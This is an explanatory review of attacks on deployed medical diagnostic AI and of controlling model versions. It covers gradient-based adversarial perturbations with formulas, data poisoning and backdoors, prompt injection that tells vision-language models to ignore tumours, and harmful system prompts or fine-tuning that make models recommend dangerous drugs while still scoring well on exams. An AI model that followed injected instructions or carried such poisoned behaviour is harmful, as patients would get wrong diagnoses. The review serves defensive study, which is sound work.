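# Defending deployed medical AI models against adversarial attacks, and controlling their versions

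## Diagnostic models in hospital use and what can go wrong with them

A diagnostic AI model is a program that takes a patient's scan, heart trace or notes and returns a finding, or a number indicating how likely a finding is. Developers make most of these models by machine learning. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) divides this process into two phases, training and inference. In training, software uses images that people have already labelled to fit a function from image to label. In inference, the finished model applies that function to new images. Hospitals use such models to mark or score suspicious spots on scans, or to move urgent cases up the reading list.

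Once a diagnostic model is in use on patients, someone has to defend it against people who deliberately alter its inputs or training data. Someone also has to control its versions, which means knowing exactly which version is running, testing any replacement, and being able to restore an earlier one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may be sold in the United States, keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The list held 1,614 devices after its update of 4 September 2026, which is recorded in the FDA's device news log, *CDRH New* (2026). That total comes from Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, which lists 1,230 of the devices under radiology and gives a total of 1,451 for a year earlier. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a company guide, gives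 the same total for the September update.

The FDA does not claim that its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, is complete. According to the list's introduction, staff find entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries. A device's inclusion also does not show that it helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registries and journals for every device cleared by early December 2025 and found only three with an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

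The radiologist Pouyan Golshani, whose company GigHz published *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), explains radiology's large share by noting that the specialty already had digital images, common file standards and systems that carry scans to the person reading them. His study did not test this explanation, but it is plausible. This infrastructure also matters for security, because an attacker or a careless update would act on the same files and routes.

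### One chest X-ray, from scanner to screen

When a patient arrives in the emergency department short of breath and has a chest X-ray, the hospital may run software that looks for abnormalities on the image. DeepHealth's Chest XRay is one such product. The FDA cleared it in September 2026 to detect and locate suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Hospitals connect these products to their systems in different ways.

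The scanner's detector measures how much radiation passes through the chest, and its software turns the readings into a grey-scale image. The scanner saves the image in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, with a header that holds the patient's identity, the view and the technical settings. Anyone who controls the workstation beside the scanner could change the pixels or the header. A scanner update can also change the contrast or noise without any change to the AI model, and processing the images afterwards may not correct this. Kulkarni and colleagues cite an experiment by Glocker and colleagues in which models could still easily identify where images came from after state-of-the-art processing meant to make them uniform.

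**Archive.** The file travels over the hospital network to the PACS, the image archive, which stores it and forwards a copy to the AI software under a routing rule. An intruder could change the image in storage or on the way. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, lists known PACS vulnerabilities and old operating systems such as Windows XP among the weak points that criminals exploit. An archive update can change how the system compresses images, or break the routing rule. If the rule breaks, the X-ray never reaches the model and no alert appears, which can look just like a normal result on a busy screen.

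Before an image reaches the model, preprocessing software crops it, shrinks it to the model's input size and rescales the grey values. Someone with access to the server could tamper with this code. An update can do similar damage by accident. For example, a new release of an image library may shrink images slightly differently, so that the same file gives the model different numbers. Some X-ray files store white as the lowest value and others as the highest. A header field records which is used, and code that misreads it gives the model an inverted image.

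The model combines the pixel values with its weights, the numbers set during training, to produce a score. An attacker could replace the weights file, or could have tampered with the training images months earlier. Updating the model usually means retraining it, which can change every weight at once.

The decision threshold is the cutoff that turns a model's score into a label. If a chest X-ray scores 0.62 for pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), the software flags it at a cutoff of 0.50 but not at 0.70, even though the model's weights are the same. Anyone who can edit the settings can therefore change diagnoses without altering the model. An update that resets the cutoff to its factory value can do the same.

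Accuracy, the figure usually reported, can hide such a change. Kulkarni and colleagues give an example of 100 test cases, 10 of them with the disease. The classifier labels 85 cases correctly, but it finds only 5 of the 10 sick patients, and 10 of its 15 alarms are false.

**Display.** The result appears as a box on the image, a line of text or a new place in the reading queue. Somebody could alter it or attach it to the wrong patient, and an interface update could rename an alert or drop it. For software that only sorts the queue, the US rule *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (Federal Register, 2020) limits the harm because the device runs in parallel with the standard of care, which stays the default for every case. If the software misses our patient's pneumothorax, a radiologist still reads the X-ray in its ordinary turn.

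### Attacks, and what counts as a version

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, without changing the model, so that the model gives a wrong output. People often do not notice the alteration. Researchers usually limit it to a perturbation size, written ε, which is the most the attacker may add to or subtract from any one pixel or signal value.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters training data so that the resulting model misbehaves, either in general or only when a chosen mark appears in the image. Researchers call the second kind a backdoor. Chang and colleagues describe a backdoor researchers planted in a chest X-ray classifier for several diseases, assuming they controlled part of the training data. A hospital that received such a model could check every incoming scan for tampering and still miss the backdoor.

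Whether an attack is worth worrying about depends on who could carry it out. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, the attacker might be a patient who wants a higher place on a surgery waiting list, can edit the pictures they upload to a telemedicine service, and knows nothing about the software that processes them. This would be a black-box attack, because the patient has no access to the model's internal parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters and can use them to calculate which pixels to change. Chang and colleagues judge that doctors and nurses usually have only black-box access too, though they have a real advantage in being able to run images through the model and see the results.

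Of the studies in that survey, 43.8% concern adversarial examples fed to a finished model, and only 8.2% concern attacks that make a system unavailable. The first figure reflects what researchers chose to study, so it doesn't indicate what criminals are likely to do.

A model version is one fixed combination of weights, preprocessing, thresholds, software libraries and settings. A new threshold makes a new version even if the product name and number on the screen stay the same, because it can change a patient's result, as it did for the X-ray that scored 0.62.

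Generative models, which write free text, will widen the definition further. The FDA published a discussion paper on them in August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (Mondaq, 2026) summarises the agency's view that such devices change through their prompts, guardrails and user interface as well as through the underlying model. Many also use another company's model, and the device maker may know little about its training data and design. According to Mesko, the FDA had authorised no generative device by September 2026, so the problem has not yet reached the US market.

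### Attack, error and drift

The same wrong answers from a diagnostic model can have different causes. If radiologists notice in June that the software is missing cases it would have caught in March, someone may be altering images, a technical fault may be feeding the model bad data, or there may be drift, a change over time in the model's inputs, its patients or medical practice.

Kulkarni and colleagues classify drift by what has changed. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for instance because the patients are older. In prior probability shift, a disease becomes more or less common, as in an epidemic. In concept drift, the link between image and label changes because radiologists revise what they count as a sign of disease. Any of these can happen suddenly, gradually or in cycles, so the speed of a decline in performance isn't enough to identify its cause. For example, a new scanner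 may cause a sudden drop that looks like sabotage.

Two cases from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, show how different the causes of problems with a deployed model can be. *Open-Source Clinical Machine Learning Models* (Harish, Price and Aphinyanaphongs, 2022) describes the first, in which an upgrade to the electronic health record accidentally changed a model's inputs. A monitoring system flagged the change, and the team fixed the problem by correcting the data mapping.

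In the second case, a model predicted whether patients would die within two months. When researchers tested it on new patients, a group with lung cancer unexpectedly outlived its predictions. Between training and testing, the FDA had approved the drug pembrolizumab, and patients who received it no longer faced the same short-term risk. Every input was correct and the software ran as designed, so repairing the data feed would not have helped.

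Some errors are present from a model's first day in use. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a study in which Zech and colleagues examined a pneumonia model trained on images from two hospitals. They found that it had learned to use the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals instead of relying on signs in the lungs. Such a model can pass its tests and then fail at a third hospital, where a newcomer might easily suspect drift or tampering.

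Input monitoring is good at catching systematic changes like those from the record upgrade, but one altered X-ray among thousands barely moves any average. Harish and colleagues argue that monitoring, done correctly, should flag attacks immediately, which seems too optimistic for the single altered image, the case that matters most here. Their article also cites reports of manipulated data that experts could not tell from real patient data. To separate the causes, an investigator needs to know more than which answers were wrong, such as whether the file the model read matches the one the scanner saved, whether anyone installed an update that week, and whether the misses cluster on one machine.

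Defending a model depends on controlling its versions, because robust accuracy, the share of cases a model still gets right under a specified attack, is measured on one version. Retraining changes which small alterations to an image change its label, so an earlier measurement is weak evidence about the retrained model until someone repeats the attack. Changing the cutoff can also make an attack easier. The X-ray above scored 0.62 against a cutoff of 0.50, so an attacker who wanted the pneumothorax missed had to lower the score by more than 0.12. If the hospital raises the cutoff to 0.60 to reduce false alarms, a reduction of little more than 0.02 is enough. Someone investigating a suspect image needs to replay it on the version that ran that day, because another version may label it correctly. Rolling back to an older version may also bring back a weakness that the newer one had fixed.

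### Who is responsible for what

The manufacturer knows the model best and has the most to disclose about it. Under the 2020 rule in the Federal Register, makers of triage software must describe their algorithms in detail, including the inputs and outputs, each major component, and how the algorithms affect clinical practice. The manufacturer also builds the updates and has to show that they work.

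The regulator reviews that evidence before the device goes on sale. In October 2025 a petition for the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from this review under certain conditions, and in April 2026 the agency refused. Part of its evidence, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that it had put on hold every submission over several years for one type of computer-aided detection software, each time partly because of deficiencies in performance testing or results. Many of these submissions came from companies that already had a similar product authorised. The agency also cited the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. As an alternative, it directed manufacturers to the predetermined change control plan,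 which lets them make specified changes that the regulator has authorised in advance. On 16 September 2026 the FDA log listed a Federal Register notice on exempting radiology detection, diagnosis and triage software.

Clinicians remain responsible for reading the image and making the diagnosis, but they may not notice when a device has become less safe. Carey reports that the FDA made this point in rejecting the petition's claim that radiologists readily detect changes that could affect a device's safety. The agency answered that the software's output may already have led to a misdiagnosis before anyone knows the patient's true condition. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The FDA was discussing ordinary changes in performance, but its argument applies with more force to an alteration that someone designed to go unnoticed.

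The hospital is responsible for the network, the archive, the user accounts and the routing rules, and it usually has some say over when to install an update. It has more to manage if it doesn't use a vendor. Harish and colleagues note that commercial products usually come with the surrounding code and infrastructure needed to keep a model working, which open-source code alone does not provide. A hospital that develops its own models also takes on the manufacturer's work, and may do so with little regulatory oversight.

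ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical devices, says hospitals report having no consistent way to know whether their AI tools perform as intended. In December 2026 it announced an FDA contract to analyse 12 months of performance data from US hospitals and build a public monitoring tool. Recruitment of hospitals runs until March 2027.

In a 2022 paper on open-source models, Harish and colleagues found that courts had yet to clarify who must pay when a patient is harmed. Judges had been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it is disputable whether software is a product. The cause of the harm is also harder to trace when a hospital has modified the model or a doctor has acted on its result.

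## How small changes to an input alter a diagnosis

A diagnostic model computes its score from all the pixels in an image. Changing one pixel by a single shade of grey hardly changes the score. But an attacker can brighten or darken every pixel by one shade, choosing whichever moves the score in the direction they want. Across tens of thousands of pixels, these changes can add up to turn a positive finding into a negative one, while the image looks unchanged to a radiologist.

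### Choosing the direction of each change

To decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, the attacker calculates a gradient, a list with one number per pixel showing how quickly the model's error grows as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker then adjusts the image to make the error larger, without changing the model's weights. Developers also use gradients in training, but they adjust the weights instead of the images, to make the error smaller.

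The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step. In slightly simplified notation, the formula given by Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, is:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

- x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and x′ is the altered image.
- y is the correct label, such as "pneumothorax".
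- L(x, y) is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output for x gets further from y.
- ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
- sign replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if it is exactly zero), which keeps the direction and discards the size.
- ε is the perturbation size, so each pixel moves by the full amount allowed.

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so directions that were right for the original image may be wrong by the end of one large step. Projected gradient descent gets around this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient before each one:

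xₜ = Π(xₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ₋₁, y)))

Here xₜ is the image after step t, and α is the step size, which is smaller than ε. Π is projection, which returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest value within the limit. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the limit instead of the original image. Ma and colleagues used 20 steps of ε/10 each, enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. The attack is called "descent" even though it raises the loss, because the same calculation can be described as lowering the negative of the loss.

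Both methods are white-box attacks when the attacker uses them directly on the target.

### Why one shade of grey can be enough

Suppose a very simple model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Its input is a 224 × 224 image, a common size, which has 50,176 pixels. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 1/255 is one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image.

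The sum is called a logit, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts it to a probability. For example, a pneumothorax logit of 1.5 for a chest X-ray converts to a probability of 0.82.

The attacker hides the pneumothorax by darkening every pixel with a positive weight by one grey level and brightening every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the logit by only 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.00004, but all 50,176 together lower it by about 1.97. The logit falls from 1.5 to −0.47 and the probability from 0.82 to 0.39, which is below the 0.50 cutoff, so the model no longer raises an alert.

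Random noise of the same size barely moves the logit. If each pixel goes up or down with equal probability, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical net movement grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. For 50,176 pixels, the square root is 224, so the logit typically moves by 224 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.009. The deliberate change moves it 224 times as far. A model can therefore pass a test on noisy images and still have no resistance to an attack.

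Images that score near the cutoff need even less change to alter the diagnosis. The X-ray from the previous section, which scored 0.62, has a logit of 0.49. In this simple model, an attacker could lower its score to a cutoff of 0.50 by changing about a quarter of the pixels by one grey level each. If the hospital had raised the cutoff to 0.60, changing about 2,150 pixels, or 4% of the image, would be enough.

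Many real diagnostic networks consist of parts that behave almost linearly over small ranges, although the networks as a whole are not linear and their weights vary in size. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) gives this near-linear behavior as the usual explanation for adversarial examples.

### The first tests on medical models

Research on attacks against diagnostic models largely goes back to that preprint. Ma and colleagues also mention another preprint from the same year, in which Paschali and colleagues used small changes to inputs to compare how robust different models were. They found modest drops in performance that varied from model to model.

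Finlayson and colleagues built one model to detect diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) in photographs of the eye, another to detect pneumothorax in chest X-rays, and a third to detect melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. All three began as ResNet-50, an image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, continuing their training on medical images.

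The attacks used 20 steps of projected gradient descent with an ε of 0.02, which is about five grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The white-box attack used the target model's gradients. The black-box attack used the gradients of a second model, which had the same design but was trained separately, to alter the images before they were given to the target.

The researchers also tried a patch, a visible square that the attacker pastes onto the image. The same patch works on any image, in any position, so an attacker could in principle attach it to a camera lens without touching the hospital's computers. As a control, they pasted in pieces of real images that the model had rated as very strong examples of the wrong class. The models' accuracy in each test was as follows.

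| Input | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Small changes, white-box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Small changes, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

With an accuracy of zero, the models labeled every sick patient healthy and every healthy patient sick. Guessing would have been right about half the time on a balanced two-way choice. The models' average confidence in these wrong answers was 100%, compared with 90% to 96% on unaltered images. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor for checking would have caught none of these errors.

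The control patch, a piece of an ordinary X-ray pasted in the wrong place, harmed the chest X-ray model more than its 92.1% accuracy suggests. AUC is a better measure here. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The patch reduced the model's AUC from 0.937 to 0.539. Guessing gives 0.5, so the patch made the model's scores nearly useless.

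The preprint is mostly about fraud, but it also gives two reasons why attacks are easier in medicine. First, hospitals take scans in standard positions with standard exposures, so someone who alters an X-ray file doesn't have to allow for changing light and angles, as they would if they altered a road sign to confuse a self-driving car. Second, specialists often disagree about borderline images, so an expert who reviews a suspicious result may not be able to tell that it's wrong. Borderline images need the smallest change when the model's score is also close to its cutoff.

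### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues think medical image models are easier to attack than models for ordinary photographs. They used the same three tasks and type of network, but made much smaller changes to the images. At an ε of 1/255, projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to zero on eye photographs and chest X-rays and to 0.4% on skin photographs. Even the one-step method reduced accuracy to 1.2% on eye photographs, 1.9% on chest X-rays, and 30% on skin photographs. They say attacks on ordinary photographs often need an ε of more than 8/255 to succeed reliably.

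This comparison mixes two kinds of attack. Ma and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success on the medical images, while the figure for ordinary photographs comes from another team's attacks, which had to produce one particular wrong label, a harder task. The medical results suggest that causing any wrong label gets easier when the model has more labels to choose from. With an ε of 0.3/255, the one-step attack left the chest X-ray model 16.3% accurate with two labels, but only 3.0% accurate with four. (Accuracy before the attack was also lower with four labels, at 84% against 94%, which explains a small part of the gap.) An ImageNet model chooses among 1,000 labels, so an attack that could cause any wrong one might succeed well below 8/255.

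The chest X-ray model was also poor. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 94%, but its AUC was only 0.61, so it was not much better than guessing at distinguishing patients with a pneumothorax from those without. We may not learn much from it about how a good model would perform under attack.

One of the two explanations Ma and colleagues offer for the difference they found is that medical images are full of fine biological texture, which gives the model large areas where a small change affects the output. They admit that texture can't fully explain the difference, because some ordinary photographs have complex textures too.

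They put more weight on the size of the network. ResNet-50 was designed to tell 1,000 kinds of object apart, and they argue that it is far too complex for choosing between two diagnoses. As evidence, they plot how the loss changes around individual images. It rises very steeply around the medical images but stays fairly flat around the photographs.

The plots show that the medical models are sensitive, but not that network size is the reason. A direct test would be to train a small network and a large one on the same X-rays until they were equally accurate, then check whether it took a larger ε to fool the small one. Ma and colleagues attacked only ResNet-50. They also trained for 300 passes through the data, which could have made the loss steeper whatever the network's size. In the linear example, the attack worked because the sum of the weights was large compared with the distance to the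 cutoff, which could also be true of a smaller network.

If they were right, a manufacturer could gain some protection by choosing a smaller network, without paying to train it on altered images. That possibility makes the missing experiment worth doing. For now, the more reliable finding is that an undefended diagnostic network can fail when its input changes by about one grey level.

### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

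Most attackers would not have a commercial model's weights. They can build or download a substitute model, calculate the changes on that, and hope the altered image also fools the target. Researchers call this transfer.

The linear example shows why changes designed for one model can also work against another. Suppose a second model gives the X-ray the same original score and has weights of the same size, but only some have the same sign as in the first model. The attacker's changes lower the second model's score at the pixels where the signs match and raise it at the others. If half of the signs match, the effects cancel out. If 75% match, the logit falls by about 0.98, half of the 1.97 drop in the first model. The X-ray that scored 0.62 would reach the 0.50 cutoff if about 62% of the signs matched, and the one that scored 0.82 would need about 88%.

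Two models trained to find the same disease tend to rely on similar patterns, so their gradients agree more often than they would by chance. Starting from the same pretrained network may increase the agreement. Finlayson and colleagues observe that nearly all of the most successful published medical image models came from a small set of networks trained on ImageNet, and suggest that this could help an attacker. Their own black-box test was a fairly easy case, because the substitute and the target had the same design. Even so, the attack did not transfer reliably, and the skin model still classified 37.9% of the altered images correctly.

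Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, studied transfer on a larger scale. They used four convolutional networks, which analyse an image through small neighbouring areas, and three vision transformers, which relate all parts of the image to one another. They ran seven attacks at five perturbation sizes, from 2/255 to 32/255, on tissue slides, skin images, eye images and chest X-rays, for a total of 3,500 combinations.

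On average, attacks built on one convolutional network succeeded against another 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the pair, while attacks built on one transformer succeeded against another 91% to 93% of the time. An attack that combined the gradients of several substitute models transferred best, at 92%, compared with about 81% for each of the other methods. The researchers tested transfer only within each family, so the results don't show whether an attack built on a convolutional network would work on a transformer.

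They mainly argue that attack success rate, the share of images that a model gets wrong after the change, is not enough to measure the danger. When they increased ε sixteenfold, the black-box success rate for convolutional networks rose only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Success was almost unrelated to three measures of how much the image had changed, with correlations no stronger than 0.17, so an attack that nobody could see could get the same score as one that anyone would notice.

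The flat success rates probably have a simpler explanation. Curl and colleagues used the networks with their ImageNet weights and did not fine-tune them on the medical tasks. A network that has never learned to tell nine types of tissue apart will get most of them wrong even without an attack. Random guessing would produce an error rate of 89% with nine classes, 86% with seven and 80% with five, and the researchers would have counted all of those errors as successful attacks. The attacks had some effect, since white-box attacks succeeded more often than black-box ones, but it's hard to say how much. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, where the models had learned their tasks, accuracy fell steeply as ε increased.

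An attack's success rate is useful only when reported with the perturbation size, the model's accuracy before the attack, and some evidence of whether a person would notice the change. Readers can learn little from a manufacturer's claim that "90% of attacks failed" if it omits these.

### An attack on models that write reports

A vision-language model takes images and text together as input and produces text. It might return a paragraph describing a scan instead of a label and a probability, so an attacker has to change the paragraph's meaning while keeping it believable.

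*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) presents MedFocusLeak, an attack that changes only the background of a scan and leaves the part a doctor would examine unaltered. It also aims to shift the model's attention (the internal weighting of how much each part of the image contributes to the answer) away from the disease and towards the altered background. The researchers calculated the changes on freely available image models and then tested them on six others, so this is a black-box attack that depends on transfer.

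The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, mammograms, ultrasound and skin images. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to the original and altered images and rated the attack from 0 to 1. A high rating meant that an important diagnostic detail had changed in a plausible way. A low rating meant that nothing important had changed, or that the new answer described a different kind of scan.

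MedFocusLeak's average ratings were 0.79 against InternVL and 0.75 against Qwen2.5-VL, two general models with public weights, and 0.68 against BioMedLlama-Vision, a medical model. Against GPT-5, its ratings ranged from 0.46 on chest X-rays to 0.51 on skin images, excluding ultrasound, where the paper labels the GPT-5 results "predicted". On mammograms it scored 0.49 against GPT-5, only slightly better than the 0.43 of the best earlier attack. The averages also cover large differences between types of scan. Against BioMedLlama-Vision, the rating was 0.93 on MRI and 0.29 on mammograms.

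These numbers are scores on the researchers' own scale, not the share of patients who got a wrong diagnosis. A score of 0.4 to 0.6 means a partial or ambiguous change, so the attack on GPT-5 was on average only a partial success. Some individual failures were still serious. In one example, a model's description of a brain MRI changed from a possible tumour to a completely normal scan.

The attack may also be easier to see than Ghosh and colleagues suggest. They allowed changes of up to 16/255, sixteen times as large as those that defeated the models in Ma and colleagues' study. Medical interns who compared the images rated their quality 3.5 out of 5 on average, where 5 meant indistinguishable from the original and 3 meant noticeably changed but still readable. Smaller changes are harder to see, but they weaken the attack. With a limit of 4/255, the rating for Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.74 to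 0.43.

Simple filters also helped. The researchers added random noise to the altered images or ran them through ComDefend, a program that compresses and rebuilds an image to try to remove the attacker's changes. After filtering, the rating was about 0.51 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.32 for BioMedLlama-Vision, down from 0.75 and 0.68 in the main test, a reduction of roughly a third for the first model and half for the second. This is a useful gain for little effort, but much of the attack's effect remained, and the attacker had not adapted the changes to get past the filter.

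### Text that a model follows as an instruction

Prompt injection is a different kind of attack in which the attacker adds a written instruction to something a language model will process, such as a scan or a patient record. The model receives the doctor's request and the patient's data as parts of the same input and cannot reliably separate commands from material it should only describe. A sentence in the corner of a CT image can therefore change the answer in the same way as a sentence from the doctor. The attack involves no gradient or perturbation size, and the attacker only needs to know that the model can read text.

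Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, asked four models from 2024 to describe images from 18 patients, all of whom had a confirmed cancer that was easy to see. They added instructions to ignore the tumour, placing them in the text of the request, in the image itself, or in an image that came just before it. In the images, they made the lettering large and clear, low in contrast, or very small.

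The added instructions raised the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the tumour from 17% to 57%. The rate rose from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. The study's 594 attacks were repeated tests on the same 18 images, so the exact percentages could be quite different with other patients, but an increase this large is hard to dismiss, and it appeared in every model. Even without an attack, the models made too many mistakes to be used for diagnosis.

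Hiding the text with low-contrast lettering made little difference for GPT-4o and Reka Core, but it lowered Claude 3 Opus's miss rate from 69% to 14%. Clusmann and colleagues also tried instructing the models to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first answer, and doing both. None of these defenses worked for three of the models, but the ethical instructions reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

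*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models on 100 short clips of operations and endoscopies, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or finding a polyp. Misleading text in the request reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 80% to 45% and that of its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 74% to 26%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro was more resistant but still far from safe. When the text appeared in the video, it did more damage the longer it stayed on screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 71% accurate when the text appeared briefly at the start and 50% when it was there throughout.

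In tests of MedFocusLeak, Ghosh and colleagues found lower attack ratings for models that reason step by step before answering, and concluded that reasoning may offer some protection. In the surgical study, Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by giving the same models the same bleeding clips with and without a request to reason in steps. With misleading text on screen, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL from 42% to 67% but lowered that of GPT-o4-mini-high from 50% to 37%. With only ten clips, neither change could be measured very precisely, but the results give no reason to rely on reasoning as a defence.

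Instructions can also come from the software around the model. Many products place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of every question, and doctors usually can't see it. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) added harmful instructions to the system prompt and tested models on about 200 summaries of real hospital notes. With these instructions, GPT-4 recommended a COVID-19 vaccine for 4% of patients, down from 100%. It suggested a dangerous drug combination for 81%, up from 0.5%, and an MRI scan for 89%, up from 25%. GPT-4o's answers changed similarly.

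These results are less surprising than they look, because the models are supposed to follow the system prompt. They show how much damage someone with access to the supplier's settings could do, but not that a sentence buried in a patient's notes would have the same effect. The one model that changed relatively little, PMC-Llama 13B, was simply bad at following instructions. For version control, changing one sentence in the system prompt can therefore matter as much as new weights.

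Yang and colleagues tried rewording the prompts automatically before they reached the model. This reduced the success rate of the prompt attacks by an average of 33 percentage points on GPT-4o, but by only 6 points on Llama-3.3 70B.

The researchers also put the harmful behaviour into the models themselves by fine-tuning them on deliberately wrong answers. GPT-4o then recommended the vaccine for 20% of patients, compared with 99.5% when it was fine-tuned on correct answers. Yet its score on MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, was 78.9%, against 81.9% for the version trained on correct answers. The versions trained to recommend dangerous drugs or unnecessary tests also scored about as well on MedQA as their counterparts trained on correct answers. A hospital that compared versions only by their exam scores would have had little reason to reject the harmful ones.

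## Who could attack, and how the route from scanner to model is secured

An attacker needs a reason to change a diagnosis and a way to reach the image, the model or its settings. A clinic that photographs its own patients and sends the pictures to an insurer already has both, while a criminal in another country first has to get through the hospital's network.

### What each attacker wants and needs

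A provider (a doctor, clinic or hospital that bills for care) might want a model to confirm a disease that justifies a payment. Chang and colleagues list unnecessary treatment and phantom billing, which means charging for services the patient never received, among the possible motives. They cite a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, 76 of them medical professionals, over fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. The case is evidence only of motive, because they don't report that anyone in it tampered with a model. A provider needs little extra access, since it controls the images before they leave the building.

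Insurers have the opposite interest. Chang and colleagues think organisations like these may have the most money at stake, but such organisations usually have little access to a hospital's model and would need an accomplice. An insurer that runs its own model on submitted images would not need one.

An insider, such as a technician or an IT worker, may attack for money, for revenge or to falsify research. Insiders already have an account or a key to the room. A company that hosts the model in the cloud has even more access. Chang and colleagues note that researchers usually assume such a company might look at patients' data but would not tamper with the model.

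Outside intruders have to get into the hospital's network and then reach the archive. Most want a ransom, but in *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) also imagine someone adding a cancer to a politician's scan to make the politician step down. They also describe a new kind of ransom, in which the intruder alters a few scans and demands payment to reveal which ones. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, the Italian physician Renato Cuocolo describes much the same scheme, which he still treats as a future attack.

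If a regulator let an algorithm measure how patients' scans had changed, a trial sponsor, usually a drug company, could alter the scans taken after treatment to help get its product approved. It would need to reach those files before the algorithm read them, which may be easy if the sponsor or its contractor collects them. The reward could be very large. In their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues cite an estimate of $1.67 billion for the median revenue of a cancer drug four years after approval.

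### The argument from insurance fraud

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) makes the best-known case for taking these attackers seriously. It begins with the US billing system, in which insurers process billions of claims a year and their decisions direct trillions of dollars. Insurers want to pay as little as possible, and they increasingly use machine learning to check claims. Providers want to be paid as much as possible, so they have a reason to adjust what they submit until an algorithm accepts it.

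Providers already do this without any advanced technique. In upcoding, they bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome, such as high blood pressure, rather than the syndrome itself, because insurers would probably reject a claim that combined it with obesity. This practice is harder to condemn, since every code on the resulting claim is true. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues call it a grey zone and argue that the incentives for more sophisticated attacks may already exist.

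They expect the methods to escalate. For example, an insurer might pay for the removal of a mole only if a melanoma model calls the photograph malignant. Dishonest clinics might begin by sending photographs of other patients' moles. Once the insurer started checking that each photograph came from the right patient, the clinics would switch to making tiny alterations to the right patient's photograph. Such a check would miss these alterations, as Finlayson and colleagues explain in their 2018 preprint. Eye, chest and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software can detect a swapped image by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones, but a slightly altered image of the right patient would still match.

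Some alterations would be hard to prove dishonest. Rotating a photograph to a particular angle can fool a model, and a dermatologist could have held the camera at that angle anyway. The attacker may also mean well. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain a patient needs an opioid and types phrases into the record to get the prescription past an insurer's risk model.

The mole example only works if insurers use image models to approve claims. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, Finlayson (2019) admitted that he could not find an insurer or regulator that did, so he called attacks on imaging hypothetical. He expected this to change as image models became established.

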